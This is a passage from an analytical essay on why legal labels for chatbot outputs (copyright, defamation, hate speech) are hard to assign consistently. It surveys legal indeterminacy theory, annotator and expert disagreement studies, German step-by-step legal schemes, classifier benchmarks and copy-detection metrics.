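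Dworkin's view is little help to someone assigning labels. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, in *Legal Indeterminacy* (1995), separates whether a correct outcome exists from whether anyone can be justified in identifying it, and a developer needs an answer that somebody can identify. Dworkin's view also requires most moral and political questions to have right answers, as Guest (2016) notes in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, and many people doubt that they do.

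Dworkin mentioned a rule that would settle every doubtful case. If it is not true that a contract is sacrilegious, judges could treat it as not sacrilegious. He did not recommend this rule, and used it only to show that a vague word need not leave a gap in the law. MLCommons' guidance works in much the same way, leaning towards treating truly ambiguous content as benign. It gives every output a label, but a benign label may mean only that the annotators were unsure.

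Critical Legal Studies, a left-wing movement among American legal scholars, went much further than Hart. Yablon (1985), in *The Indeterminacy of the Law*, defends its claim that legal doctrine never fully explains why a case came out as it did. A skilled advocate can find authority for either side of any case. Yablon thinks this is consistent with lawyers often predicting results successfully, which clients pay them to do. Past cases can be a good guide to future ones without forcing judges to decide them a particular way, just as one year's rainfall is a good guide to the next year's without causing it. To predict what a federal trial judge will do, he would look first at that judge's own recent decisions, and would put Supreme Court cases perhaps fourth.

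If doctrine never determines an answer, a classifier can be right or wrong only about what a court would do, not about whether an output is unlawful. But Yablon's method of prediction depends on knowing the judge, and a classifier that is given only a conversation has no information about who would hear the case.

Solum (1987), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, argues that the strongest version of the indeterminacy claim, that any case could come out any way, is false. A single easy case refutes it, and he offers the first paragraph of his abstract, which does not slander the novelist Gore Vidal. Leiter is unimpressed by such examples because nobody would ever sue over them. Test sets can have the same flaw. A developer could make copyright law look almost perfectly clear by adding a thousand sonnets about the sea to the test set.

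The Legal Realists, American scholars and judges who shared much of Holmes's outlook, made a more modest claim. As Leiter (2009) reads them, most thought that legal reasoning is indeterminate in most cases that reach an appeal court. Even if they were right, the law could still be clear about most chatbot outputs.

Solum also distinguishes "indeterminate" law, which is consistent with every imaginable result, from "underdeterminate" law, which is consistent with several results but rules out others. For example, the law might permit any damages award from $10,000 to $50,000 but not one of $5 million. A yes-or-no label cannot represent underdeterminate law, because if the law permits more than one of the two answers, it rules out neither.

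Suppose there is no right answer on whether the film sequel or the mapmaker story infringes. Of the other three flagged outputs, the lyrics and the thriller clearly infringe, and the poem clearly does not. Precision is 67% (2/3) if the developer leaves out the two unclear outputs, 40% if it counts both as non-infringing, and 80% if it counts both as infringing. Only the 67% figure compares the classifier with the law, and it covers only three of the five flagged outputs.

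### Construct validity

Social scientists have a similar difficulty when they measure things like democracy or ideology, whose definitions people dispute. They ask about construct validity, meaning whether a measurement captures the concept it is named after. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate generative AI should do the same. They distinguish four levels, which apply to copyright labels as follows:

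| Level | For a copyright label |
|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people mean by the term | Copyright infringement |
| Systematized concept: one explicit definition | Repeating 25 or more consecutive words from a work in copyright |
| Measurement instrument: the procedure for applying the definition | Instructions to labelers and a rule for combining their answers |
| Measurement | The labels |

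Wallach and colleagues find that AI researchers often skip the second level and go straight from a broad idea to a procedure. Labelers then rely on their own understandings of the idea, which may conflict. One of their examples is regurgitation, in which a model repeats its training data. A researcher measuring it has to decide whether a translation counts and whether a match must be 30 or 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and each choice changes what the result means.

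Separating the levels helps to identify the source of a disagreement. If one lawyer labels the mapmaker story by the 25-word rule and another by what a jury would do, they disagree about the definition, and more training for labelers will not help. If both use the 25-word rule but one miscounts, the error is in applying the rule.

Wallach and colleagues consider comparing a classifier's answers with a labeled dataset to be only one narrow test of validity. They list several others, some of which can expose a bad label even when nobody knows the right one. Content validity concerns whether the definition covers the important parts of the concept. The 25-word rule has poor content validity because a novel's characters and plot can be protected too. Discriminant validity concerns whether the measurement differs from measurements of other things. If defamation labels matched rudeness labels almost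 exactly, the labelers would probably be marking insults, many of which are lawful opinions. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the measurement, such as blocking book reviews that contain a lawful quotation.

None of these tests is decisive by itself. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), on evaluating generative AI, describes validity as a cumulative argument from several kinds of evidence, not a checklist. For a policy label, part of that argument is whether the policy defines the harm or leaves labelers to decide what counts. Meta's rule against responses that "may violate" intellectual property rights leaves it to labelers, because it doesn't specify a level of risk.

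## How often annotators and legal experts disagree

Several studies have found that careful people often read the same item in different ways. A developer can mostly cancel out careless mistakes by hiring more labelers and taking a majority vote, but this does not work for disagreements between careful labelers.

### Disagreement that more raters do not remove

*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) measured how much annotators disagree on a simple language task. Raters saw two sentences and used a slider to show how likely the second was to be true if the first was. Fifty people rated each of about 500 pairs, and an average of 39 ratings per pair remained after the researchers removed unreliable raters and unusable answers.

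Careless ratings should scatter around a single value. For each sentence pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted one statistical model with a single peak and another that could have several, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had set aside. Most pairs had a single peak, but 20% had a second peak that accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. In one of these, raters disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Adding raters would only give a more precise estimate of how many people hold each view.

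Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether the raters disagreed because two short sentences gave them too little context. They collected ratings for single words, for full sentences and for sentences with a whole paragraph of context. Disagreement grew with the amount of text, with the variance of the ratings rising from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Fatigue may explain some of the increase, since paragraphs take more effort to read. But the result suggests that lawyers might not agree on legal labels even with a fuller file, which would supply missing facts but might also give them more to disagree about.

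### Safety labels from ordinary raters

The best-known evidence on disagreement about chatbot safety comes from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 123 people in the US, aiming for a balance of age and ethnic groups. Everyone rated the same 350 conversations, in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 answered 16 questions per conversation, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of unsafe. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

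Each conversation also had a gold label from a trust and safety expert, which a pool of five experts had verified. The gold label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of the conversations. The expert was usually stricter, labelling 30% of the conversations unsafe when the crowd had labelled them safe, while the reverse happened on only 4%. Many developers would accept either source as a gold standard, despite this disagreement.

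Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate sincere disagreement from error. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to do so by fitting a short set of rules to each DICES rater's labels and comparing it with rules fitted to the gold labels. They found three kinds of disagreement:

| Kind of disagreement | Example from DICES | Remedy |
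|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood task | Raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although they were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply | Clearer instructions and better quality control |
| Ambiguous policy | Raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting an offensive remark | A policy that covers the case |
| Different values | Millennials were more likely than older raters to object when a chatbot responded kindly to a flat-Earther and moved on to Mount Everest | A decision about whose views should count |

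Only misunderstanding the task clearly produces label errors. Nobody asked the raters what they were thinking, so the rules are guesses about it. Oesterling and colleagues also seem to have kept the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues dropped, which would make mistakes look more common.

How much raters disagree also depends on what they are rating. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. The raters disagreed most about prompts of intermediate to fairly high harm, such as a question about which tools the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variance in ratings, while the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the model included combinations of traits.

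Li and colleagues deliberately picked borderline prompts. MLCommons avoided them in its v0.5 benchmark, and its annotators mostly agreed. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) also reports high agreement on how harmful chatbot outputs were, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it also works for more than two raters and for graded scales.

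Small disagreements on a graded scale can matter more when a classifier needs yes-or-no labels. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), annotators most often disagreed over whether an output was "not at all" or "mildly" harmful, and almost never gave ratings at opposite ends of the scale. If a developer set the cutoff between "not at all" and "mildly", each of these disagreements would produce opposite labels.

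### What detailed rules can fix

Many disagreements should disappear if the rules say what to do in doubtful cases. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes long rulebooks written at the technology company Cisco, one for each category of harm. The harassment rulebook has over 300 lines. Human annotators and three language models from different companies applied the rulebooks to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. The table shows how often three raters did not all agree on whether the user was trying to cause or obtain harm.

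| Category | Three people | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

Non-violent crime is the broadest of the three categories. It includes drug manufacturing and cybercrime, and it is the only one that includes copyright infringement. When the majority of annotators and the majority of models gave different answers, Berlin and Swanda read the conversations and found two common mistakes by the annotators. They would file a conversation under a related category, such as financial harm, and forget that it was also a non-violent crime. They also reacted to alarming words without working through the rulebook, for example when a death threat had no identifiable target.

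Much of the human disagreement in this study was therefore label error. Berlin and Swanda think the rulebooks are too long for a person to keep in mind. The models' agreement shows that different models interpret the text similarly, which is useful for a policy label, but not that a court would read the law the same way.

Models agree much less when they follow different rules. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared three safety classifiers on the same chatbot responses and found that kappa between pairs ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. On questions about fraud, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard flagged about 15% and 16% of responses, while Google's ShieldGemma flagged 0.2%. ShieldGemma applied four policies, none specifically about fraud. A developer who uses labels from one of these classifiers also adopts its definition of harm.

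### When the raters are experts

Experts like those who annotated suicide and self-harm responses for MLCommons may notice more than ordinary annotators and still disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. They first spent 90 minutes practicing with the eight rating scales and discussing their differences.

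Their agreement was still poor. Jafari and colleagues measured it with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight scales, and researchers usually regard values below 0.40 as poor. Replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts were among the most disputed, and replies about ADHD were the least disputed.

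The lowest figure was for how clearly the chatbot stated its own limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 on this scale, and explained in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the colleague scored 4.

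Both psychiatrists could explain their standard and would presumably stand by it, so their disagreement is reasonable. An average score of 3 would match neither view. A developer could end the dispute by writing a rule about the reminder, but the label would then record compliance with that rule instead of psychiatric judgment. The study had only three raters, chosen by the researchers for their different backgrounds, so it cannot show how common such splits are.

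Expert disagreements can also be large. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated how chatbots handled simulated users who might be suicidal. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm" (27.5% of 229 disagreements).

### Legal experts and hateful tweets

Some researchers have asked people with legal training to decide whether a text breaks the law. In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) took 100 English tweets that crowd workers had labeled as hateful towards women or immigrants. Three annotators read the hate speech laws of Greece, Italy and the UK in English and judged whether each tweet was prosecutable under them.

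The three annotators whom Korre and colleagues call experts were early in their careers. One was a PhD candidate in criminal law, one was a master's student in criminology, and one held a master's degree in European law. Each spent about three hours studying the laws and another seven judging the tweets, which sometimes required researching slang, hashtags and abbreviations.

| Law | Average kappa | All three said prosecutable | Two did | One did | None did |
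|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0.19 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Italy | 0.42 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 58 |
| UK | 0.43 | 8 | 11 | 22 | 59 |

A majority vote would hide most of this disagreement. Under Greek law, it would label 20 tweets positive, including 16 that one of the three annotators had rejected. Under UK law, 11 of the 19 positive labels would have a dissenter, and under Italian law, 16 of 25 would. A classifier that labelled one of these disputed tweets negative would lose recall, even though a minority of the experts had given it the same label.

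The annotators struggled most to decide whether a tweet could incite violence against a group. One tweet read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two annotators thought that a call for deportation did not necessarily have a racial motive. The third judged the tweet prosecutable because of when it was written, the political climate and the reference to a wall on the US–Mexico border. Korre and colleagues thought both sides could be right, and concluded that the guidelines should have told annotators whether to consider the political background.

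Such an instruction would remove one source of disagreement, but annotators could still disagree about what incites violence. Other researchers have labeled German texts by splitting the offense in an EU hate speech law into steps, but Korre and colleagues had the annotators apply each law as a whole. They also point out that differences in interpretation lead to many appeals, so judges disagree too.

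Some differences came from the laws themselves. The Italian law does not cover gender, so it does not apply to many tweets about women, and the annotators found tweets about immigrants prosecutable more often under UK law than under the other two. A single label for all three countries would have mixed these legal differences with disagreements among the annotators.

Korre and colleagues kept the disagreement in their data by turning the number of votes into four classes, from "not prosecutable" to "prosecutable", and then trained and tested several language models on these classes. The models did not always do best on the countries on which the annotators agreed most. The researchers also had a model label 1,000 more tweets as training data, but this did not improve the smaller models.

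### Training, second looks and hidden votes

More training can help annotators agree. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2023), four upper-year law students classified paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions by their style of reasoning. "Formal" reasoning applies rules mechanically, "grand" reasoning also weighs social and economic consequences, and a third label was for paragraphs that fit neither. Every week the team measured agreement, discussed the hardest paragraphs and revised its instructions. Agreement rose after the team introduced a chart that broke the decision into a series of questions.

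After weeks of this, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63. Given how common each label was, that implies two students would have chosen different labels for very roughly 18% of the paragraphs. The students marked only 101 of 2,748 paragraphs, or 4%, as low confidence. They must often have felt sure of a label that another student would have disputed, so asking annotators to flag doubtful items will miss many disagreements.

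A more direct way to separate label errors from reasonable disagreement is to ask annotators to recheck their labels. In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024), eight law students working in groups of two or three marked up 200 provisions after more than ten rounds of training. The researchers then told the students where their group had disagreed, without showing them the other answers, and let them revise their own.

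After the students took a second look, their agreement on the wording of exceptions rose from an alpha of 0.61 to 0.79, so many of the original differences were probably slips. Alpha for the "then" part of if-then rules went from 0.59 to 0.57, so they still disagreed about as much on where a legal consequence begins and ends. They had initially agreed best on references to other laws, with a kappa of 0.91, since these need little interpretation.

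*I beg to differ* (Braun, 2023) reviewed datasets built for machine learning in law and found that every one had removed all traces of disagreement among annotators. The datasets' creators often said little about how they had turned the original annotations into a gold standard. Someone who tests a classifier on such a dataset cannot tell whether it got a unanimous label wrong or one decided by a single vote.

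According to *Deciphering disagreement*, Braun looked at 29 publications and found an average Cohen's kappa of 0.76 and an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68. Both are much higher than the figures for the hateful tweets, but they may overstate agreement in legal datasets, because many of the makers do not report it.

### How far this applies to copyright and defamation

None of these studies had several lawyers label AI outputs for copyright infringement or defamation. Berlin and Swanda come closest with their non-violent crime category, but they do not describe their annotators as lawyers and give no separate figure for copyright.

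The reasons annotators disagreed about the tweets probably do apply to chatbot outputs. Whether a tweet incites violence depends on how people would take it, and the law offers no exact test. The same is true of whether the mapmaker story feels too much like the novel, and of whether calling Dr. Varrow a "butcher" is an insult or a charge of incompetence. The annotators were divided over "Deport them all" by how much they should read into a text from its background, and labelers of chatbot outputs face the same question.

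These kappas do not carry over to other datasets, because kappa depends on the mix of items. Suppose two lawyers label 100 chatbot outputs, of which 10 are copied song lyrics, 80 are recipes and other harmless texts, and 10 are borderline stories. They agree on all the lyrics and harmless texts, but each labels the stories as if by coin toss. They would agree on about 95 outputs and each mark about 15 as infringing, which gives a kappa of 0.80. On the ten stories alone, kappa would be about zero. Korre and colleagues used only tweets that others had already called hateful, so their set had few easy negatives and their kappas are lower than a broader sample would have given.

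The legal questions differ too. Lawyers could use hospital records to establish whether Dr. Varrow was suspended, but they have no such record for whether a tweet incites violence. With the right documents, they might agree more often about whether a statement is false than the annotators did about hate speech. Copyright labelers have to compare two works, and a long novel gives them many more chances to notice different things. Experienced copyright or defamation lawyers might also agree more than students do, although the three psychiatrists hardly agreed at all despite being fully qualified.

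## Replacing the legal question with narrower ones

Developers can often get more consistent labels by asking a narrower question than whether an output is unlawful. They can split the legal test into yes-or-no steps, or write a policy detailed enough to settle most doubtful cases. For copyright, they can also have a computer measure how much of a work an output copies. Two lawyers who disagree about whether the mapmaker story infringes copyright would probably agree on how many words it shares with the novel. Raters may agree more on a narrower question because it helps them apply the law, or because they no longer have to apply the law at all.

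### Six steps for German defamation law

German criminal law has three defamation offenses. Insult mostly covers expressions of contempt, defamation covers damaging factual claims that nobody can prove true, and intentional defamation covers claims that the speaker knows are false. Zufall, Horsmann and Zesch (2019), in *From Legal to Technical Concept*, turned all three into a series of yes-or-no questions about a tweet:

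| Step | Question | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the tweet target a living person or a specific group? | If not, it is not punishable |
| 2 | Does it disparage the target? | If not, it is not punishable |
| 3 | Is it a factual claim? | If so, the scheme stops, because a court would have to hear evidence |
| 4 | Is it an abusive insult, which breaks a taboo and serves only to defame? | If so, it is punishable |
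| 5 | Does it contribute to a topic of public interest? | If so, it is usually not punishable, unless the answer to step 6 is also yes |
| 6 | Is it abusive criticism, meant mainly to offend? | If so, it is usually punishable, unless the answer to step 5 is also yes |

If the answers to steps 5 and 6 are both yes or both no, the scheme gives no result. A judge would have to weigh the speaker's freedom of expression against the target's honor, and Zufall and colleagues did not try to reduce that judgment to a rule. Step 4 rarely decides a case, because by 2019 Germany's Constitutional Court had accepted only one statement as an abusive insult, one that called a disabled person a "cripple".

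The scheme also gives no result for the claim that a hospital suspended Dr. Varrow, because the analysis of a factual claim ends at step 3. This matters little for political tweets, most of which express opinions. But Walters and Starbuck both sued over false statements of fact, and a developer who used the scheme on chatbot outputs would get no label for statements like those.

A fully qualified lawyer applied the scheme to 1,100 German tweets, mostly about politics. Other annotators had already marked 844 of them as offensive. The lawyer found that 419 of the 844 had no valid target and that another 333 were usually not punishable, mostly because they contributed to public debate. The remaining 92 included factual claims and cases that depended on the circumstances. A classifier that detects offensive tweets is therefore a poor way to identify illegal ones.

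A second lawyer labeled 200 of the tweets. Zufall and colleagues also gave a simplified manual to crowd workers and non-law students, three of whom labeled each tweet. The student figures cover only the 390 tweets labeled by three students, and the crowd worker figures cover only the 402 labeled by three crowd workers. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the two lawyers, and between each group's majority vote and the first lawyer.

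| Decision | Second lawyer | Students | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living person | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Specific group | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Disparaging | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Factual claim | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Abusive insult | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Public interest | 0.86 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Abusive criticism | 0.68 | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| All decisions together | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

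The two lawyers gave the same answers at every step for 82% of the tweets. They agreed least on abusive criticism, which requires a judgment about the speaker's main purpose. The kappas for the later steps probably overstate agreement. A mistake about the target also counted as a mistake at the later steps, so two people who both stopped at step 1 presumably counted as agreeing on everything after it.

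The students' majority answers matched the lawyer's on every decision for only 38% of their 390 tweets. They often missed statements that are disparaging in the legal sense, which can be as mild as doubting whether John knows what he is doing. Zufall and colleagues still found the students' results encouraging, because correct answers about the target alone would rule out many tweets. That seems a sensible use of lay labels, but the students were a poor substitute for a lawyer on public interest and abusive criticism, which often decide the case.

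### What happens to the undecided tweets

GermEval, a series of competitions in analyzing German text, included a defamation task in 2026 with labels that follow the six-step scheme. The organizers released 3,263 labeled tweets from a right-wing extremist network, of which 415 (12.7%) were positive. The winning entry, *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026), had nine fine-tuned language models vote on each tweet and reached a macro-F1 of 83.02 out of 100 on 577 hidden tweets. Because negatives are so common, their F1 is probably around 95, which would put the F1 for defamatory tweets at about 71.

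A competition requires a yes or no for every tweet, which the scheme does not always give. In *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, another team (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) told its models to treat factual claims as negative. The team also labeled undecided cases negative, on the principle that doubt favors the accused, but accepted that the opposite choice would make sense for a tool that selects tweets for human review. Under this rule, a negative label can mean either that a tweet is lawful or that its text does not settle the matter. If someone tweeted that Dr. Varrow's hospital had suspended her, a classifier that flagged the tweet would be counted as wrong even if the claim were a lie.

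Gnadt and colleagues tested four open models with many different prompts. Among the prompts that used retrieved, similar labeled tweets as examples, the best had a precision of 44.5% and a recall of 74.0%. It caught about 307 of the 415 positive tweets and raised about 380 false alarms. The same model did slightly better with one fixed set of examples, reaching a macro-F1 of 75.4 instead of 73.3. A smaller model that they fine-tuned had a higher precision of 70.2% but a lower recall of 43.1%.

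More detailed instructions usually helped. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a macro-F1 of 44.0 when the prompt gave only the names and section numbers of the offenses, and 71.6 when the researchers took it through the six steps and added labeled examples. The steps and examples also showed what the labelers counted as an offense, so the higher score does not necessarily mean that GPT-5.5 applied German law better.

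A much simpler program, which found the training tweet with the most similar wording and copied its label, reached 64.4, better than most runs of the smaller models. Gnadt and colleagues suspect that it did well because the tweets share so much vocabulary, and doubt that it would work on different data. They also point out that German prosecutors usually pursue these offenses only at the victim's request, so even a correct positive label is weak evidence that anyone will be prosecuted.

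### Agreeing on the parts but not the whole

Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2022), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, used the same approach for an EU law against inciting hatred. Their scheme has two elements. A post must target a group defined by race, religion, or national or ethnic origin, or a member of such a group, and it must incite hatred or violence. Annotators mark the elements, and a fixed rule makes a post punishable if both are present. Two laypeople labeled about 1,000 German posts, and a lawyer labeled 101 of them. Kappa between each pair was as follows:

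| | Two laypeople | First layperson and lawyer | Second layperson and lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets a protected group | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Incites hatred or violence | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Incites violence | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Incites hatred | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Punishable | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Agreement (kappa) was 0.52 to 0.70 on the two elements but only 0.33 to 0.43 on the final label. The final label follows automatically from the elements, with no further interpretation, so much of the drop probably comes from combining them. Zufall and colleagues conclude instead that people agree on the facts and disagree on the interpretation.

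Suppose two annotators label 100 posts, and each gives half of the disputed "yes" answers:

| | Both say yes | Only one says yes | Both say no | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets a protected group | 30 | 10 | 60 | 0.78 |
| Incites hatred or violence | 10 | 4 | 86 | 0.81 |
| Punishable | 4 | 8 | 88 | 0.46 |

The annotators disagree about an element 14 times. In eight of these cases, both think the other element is present, so they also disagree on the final label. Eight is a lot, given that they agree on only four punishable posts. A developer who reported only the first two kappas would mislead readers about the labels used to score the classifier.

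The annotators also disagreed about part of the second element. They agreed fairly well on incitement to violence but hardly at all on incitement to hatred, which is vaguer. This disagreement had little effect on the combined figure because incitement to hatred was much rarer.

In an earlier trial, Zufall and colleagues compared this scheme with other ways of labeling 156 invented posts. They did not use real posts because the prosecutors who took part would have had to investigate every punishable one. Laypeople who had only the text of the German statute agreed very little. Those who followed a version of the scheme agreed more, both with each other and with the prosecutors. But the prosecutors agreed well without using the scheme. The scheme's steps can apparently make up for some missing legal training, but the trial does not show that lawyers need them.

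The scheme also simplifies the law. The EU lets member states limit punishment to posts that are likely to disturb public order, or that are threatening, abusive or insulting, and the scheme leaves these conditions out. It also excludes attacks on refugees in general, although German law protects them. Its labels therefore describe a minimum European standard, and a German court might decide some posts differently.

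### One classifier against two sets of labels

*Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) used these posts to test a method in which a lawyer breaks an offense into a tree of yes-or-no questions. A language model answers each question using notes from court decisions and legal commentaries, and fixed logic turns the answers into a verdict. A legal researcher spent about three hours drafting the tree for Germany's incitement offense and another four or five refining it on about 50 other cases.

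Von Cossel works at a Max Planck Institute and at the Rulemapping Group, the firm that developed the method. The experiments used a proprietary version of the method, but the models' answers are public, so others can check the scores.

There were two sets of reference labels. One contained the 868 posts on which the two laypeople agreed, after von Cossel removed the 132 on which they did not. The other contained 102 posts labeled by a single expert, only nine of them positive. Rulemapping did as follows with six language models:

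| Model | Precision, lay labels | Recall, lay labels | Precision, expert labels | Recall, expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 86% | 89% | 53% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 84% | 62% | 89% |
| GPT-o1 | 80% | 82% | 58% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 48% | 91% | 43% | 100% |
| OSS 120B | 75% | 50% | 60% | 33% |
| GPT-5 mini | 73% | 14% | 0% | 0% |

Every model had lower precision against the expert's labels than against the lay labels. Mistral Large, the best model on the lay labels, flagged eight of the expert's nine positives but also seven negatives. Because it flagged only 15 posts, its true precision on posts like these could plausibly be from 30% to 75%.

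Rulemapping still has an advantage over ordinary prompting. When von Cossel gave the models the task in a single prompt, precision ranged from 28% to 49% on the lay labels and from 23% to 36% on the expert's. Five of the six models had higher precision with Rulemapping on both sets. The exception, GPT-5 mini, flagged only one post in the expert-labelled set, and that flag was wrong. But a company that quoted only the 86% figure would give customers a number that may not be as high when measured against a lawyer's labels.

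Von Cossel thinks the expert's set probably has more borderline posts, because the lay set leaves out everything the laypeople disagreed about. Removing disputed items tends to make a test easier. The share of positives cannot explain the gap, since the published scores imply about 80 positives in the lay set, or 9%, almost the same as in the expert's. The rate of false alarms did differ, as Mistral Large wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the negatives in the lay set and 7.5% in the expert's.

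The expert may also have applied a different standard from the laypeople. Agreement between the lawyer and each layperson in the original study was low enough to make this plausible. Scoring the model against each set of labels, using only the posts that appear in both sets, could test this. If precision were still much lower against the expert's labels, borderline posts could not fully explain the difference.

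The comparison is also flawed because the tree follows the German statute, which requires that a post be suited to disturbing the public peace, while Zufall and colleagues left that requirement out of their labels. Von Cossel considers a post calling for the extermination of "German potatoes", a derogatory term for ethnic Germans, not punishable because Germans are the majority in Germany and face no realistic threat of exclusion. Under the EU scheme, the post appears to be punishable as incitement to violence against a national group. A model that applied German law correctly to this post could therefore lose recall.

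### Writing a policy that settles doubtful cases

A company can avoid some of these problems by using its own policy instead of a statute. Berlin and Swanda wrote long rulebooks of this kind, which three language models applied more consistently than three people did. They began with the public description of each category, the review team's earlier decisions on difficult cases, and the prompt of an existing classifier. When these sources conflicted, for example on whether criticizing a public figure's work is harassment, the researchers debated the question and wrote down a rule.

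They also had models from different companies label the same conversations. When the models disagreed, an AI tool traced the disagreement to a section of the rulebook and drafted a change for a person to approve. This process is good at finding vague wording, but it cannot detect a clear rule that is legally wrong, because all the models would follow the rule and agree.

The choice of definition can change many of the labels. Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 label the HarmBench conversations under six definitions of non-violent crime, including four published by other organizations. The labels from any two definitions differed for 21% to 59% of the conversations, depending on the pair.

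On real ChatGPT conversations, the rulebooks greatly reduced disagreement between models. With one-paragraph definitions, other models disagreed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on the model and category. With the full rulebooks, the rate fell below 3 per 1,000 for the three strongest of these models. For harassing intent, GPT-5.4 Mini's rate fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000. These rates look especially low because harmful conversations are rare.

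Berlin and Swanda attribute the improvement to explicit exclusions, such as fiction with no real target. Another exclusion covers civil and regulatory violations. Most copyright and defamation disputes are civil, so a similar exclusion in a policy on legal harms would produce agreement by removing most of the cases the policy was meant to cover.

A rule can also replace a hard question with an easy one. Suppose a rulebook prohibits any unsourced accusation of professional misconduct against a named person. Labelers would agree that the chatbot's statement about Dr. Varrow breaks the rule without needing the hospital's records. They would give the same label if the hospital really had suspended her, although she would then probably lose a defamation suit. This may be a good rule for a cautious company. But if a classifier had 95% precision under it, 95% of the statements it flagged would be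 unsourced accusations, and an unknown share of those would be defamatory.

Even with the full rulebooks, the strongest models had 191 disagreements. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample by hand and judged most of them truly ambiguous. Each model had cited a different provision of the same rulebook, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. More than 30 of the disagreements involved roleplay based on real people, where defamation could easily come up. The rulebooks do state how cautious labelers should be, but the models interpreted words like "high" and "moderate" differently, much as Hart would have expected with any written rule.

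The researchers kept the rulebooks private to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot compare the rules with the law. A developer who reports precision against a private policy could at least publish the policy's main exclusions.

### Measuring copied text

Counting matching words removes disagreement between labelers, because the same program will always get the same count from the same texts. But someone still has to choose what to count. A rule against 25 consecutive copied words would miss a passage in which the chatbot had changed every twentieth word. The mapmaker story might pass such a rule because its three borrowed sentences are nearly, but not exactly, identical to the novel's.

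Haviv and colleagues argue for separating memorization, meaning what a model can reproduce, from copyright infringement. An output can infringe without containing a long match, and some long matches are lawful. A count of matching words therefore helps a labeler show that copying took place and how much text was taken, but it does not settle substantial similarity or fair use.

CopyBench, a 2024 benchmark, measures non-literal as well as literal copying. According to Scharrenberg and Sun, CopyBench found that the amount of copying varied with the prompt's specificity and the output's length. A copying rate therefore depends partly on the tester's prompts and may be a poor estimate of how often ordinary users receive copied text.

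Scharrenberg and Sun's own framework, PSALM, is meant to measure more of what copyright law protects. A language model compares an original text with an AI output on writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and world building. PSALM divides each comparison into smaller tasks and rates each on a five-level scale. One task under writing style compares vocabulary, word length and formality and ignores meaning. PSALM then weights the ratings to produce a score. Separate evaluators consider parody, pastiche, quotation and stock elements of a genre.

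PSALM is much closer to the legal question than a word count, but it requires choices that the law leaves open. Courts have no fixed weights for plot and character, so whoever sets the weights in PSALM decides how much each should matter. Some of the ratings may also have little to do with infringement, since two novels can both use long, formal words without either having copied the other.

Scharrenberg and Sun tested PSALM on versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 that they had fine-tuned on translations of historical Dutch literature. Fine-tuning made the outputs more similar to the books on every dimension relevant to infringement. A further round of training, meant to make the models forget the books, reduced the similarity but did not remove it. PSALM therefore seems to detect the influence of the training texts.

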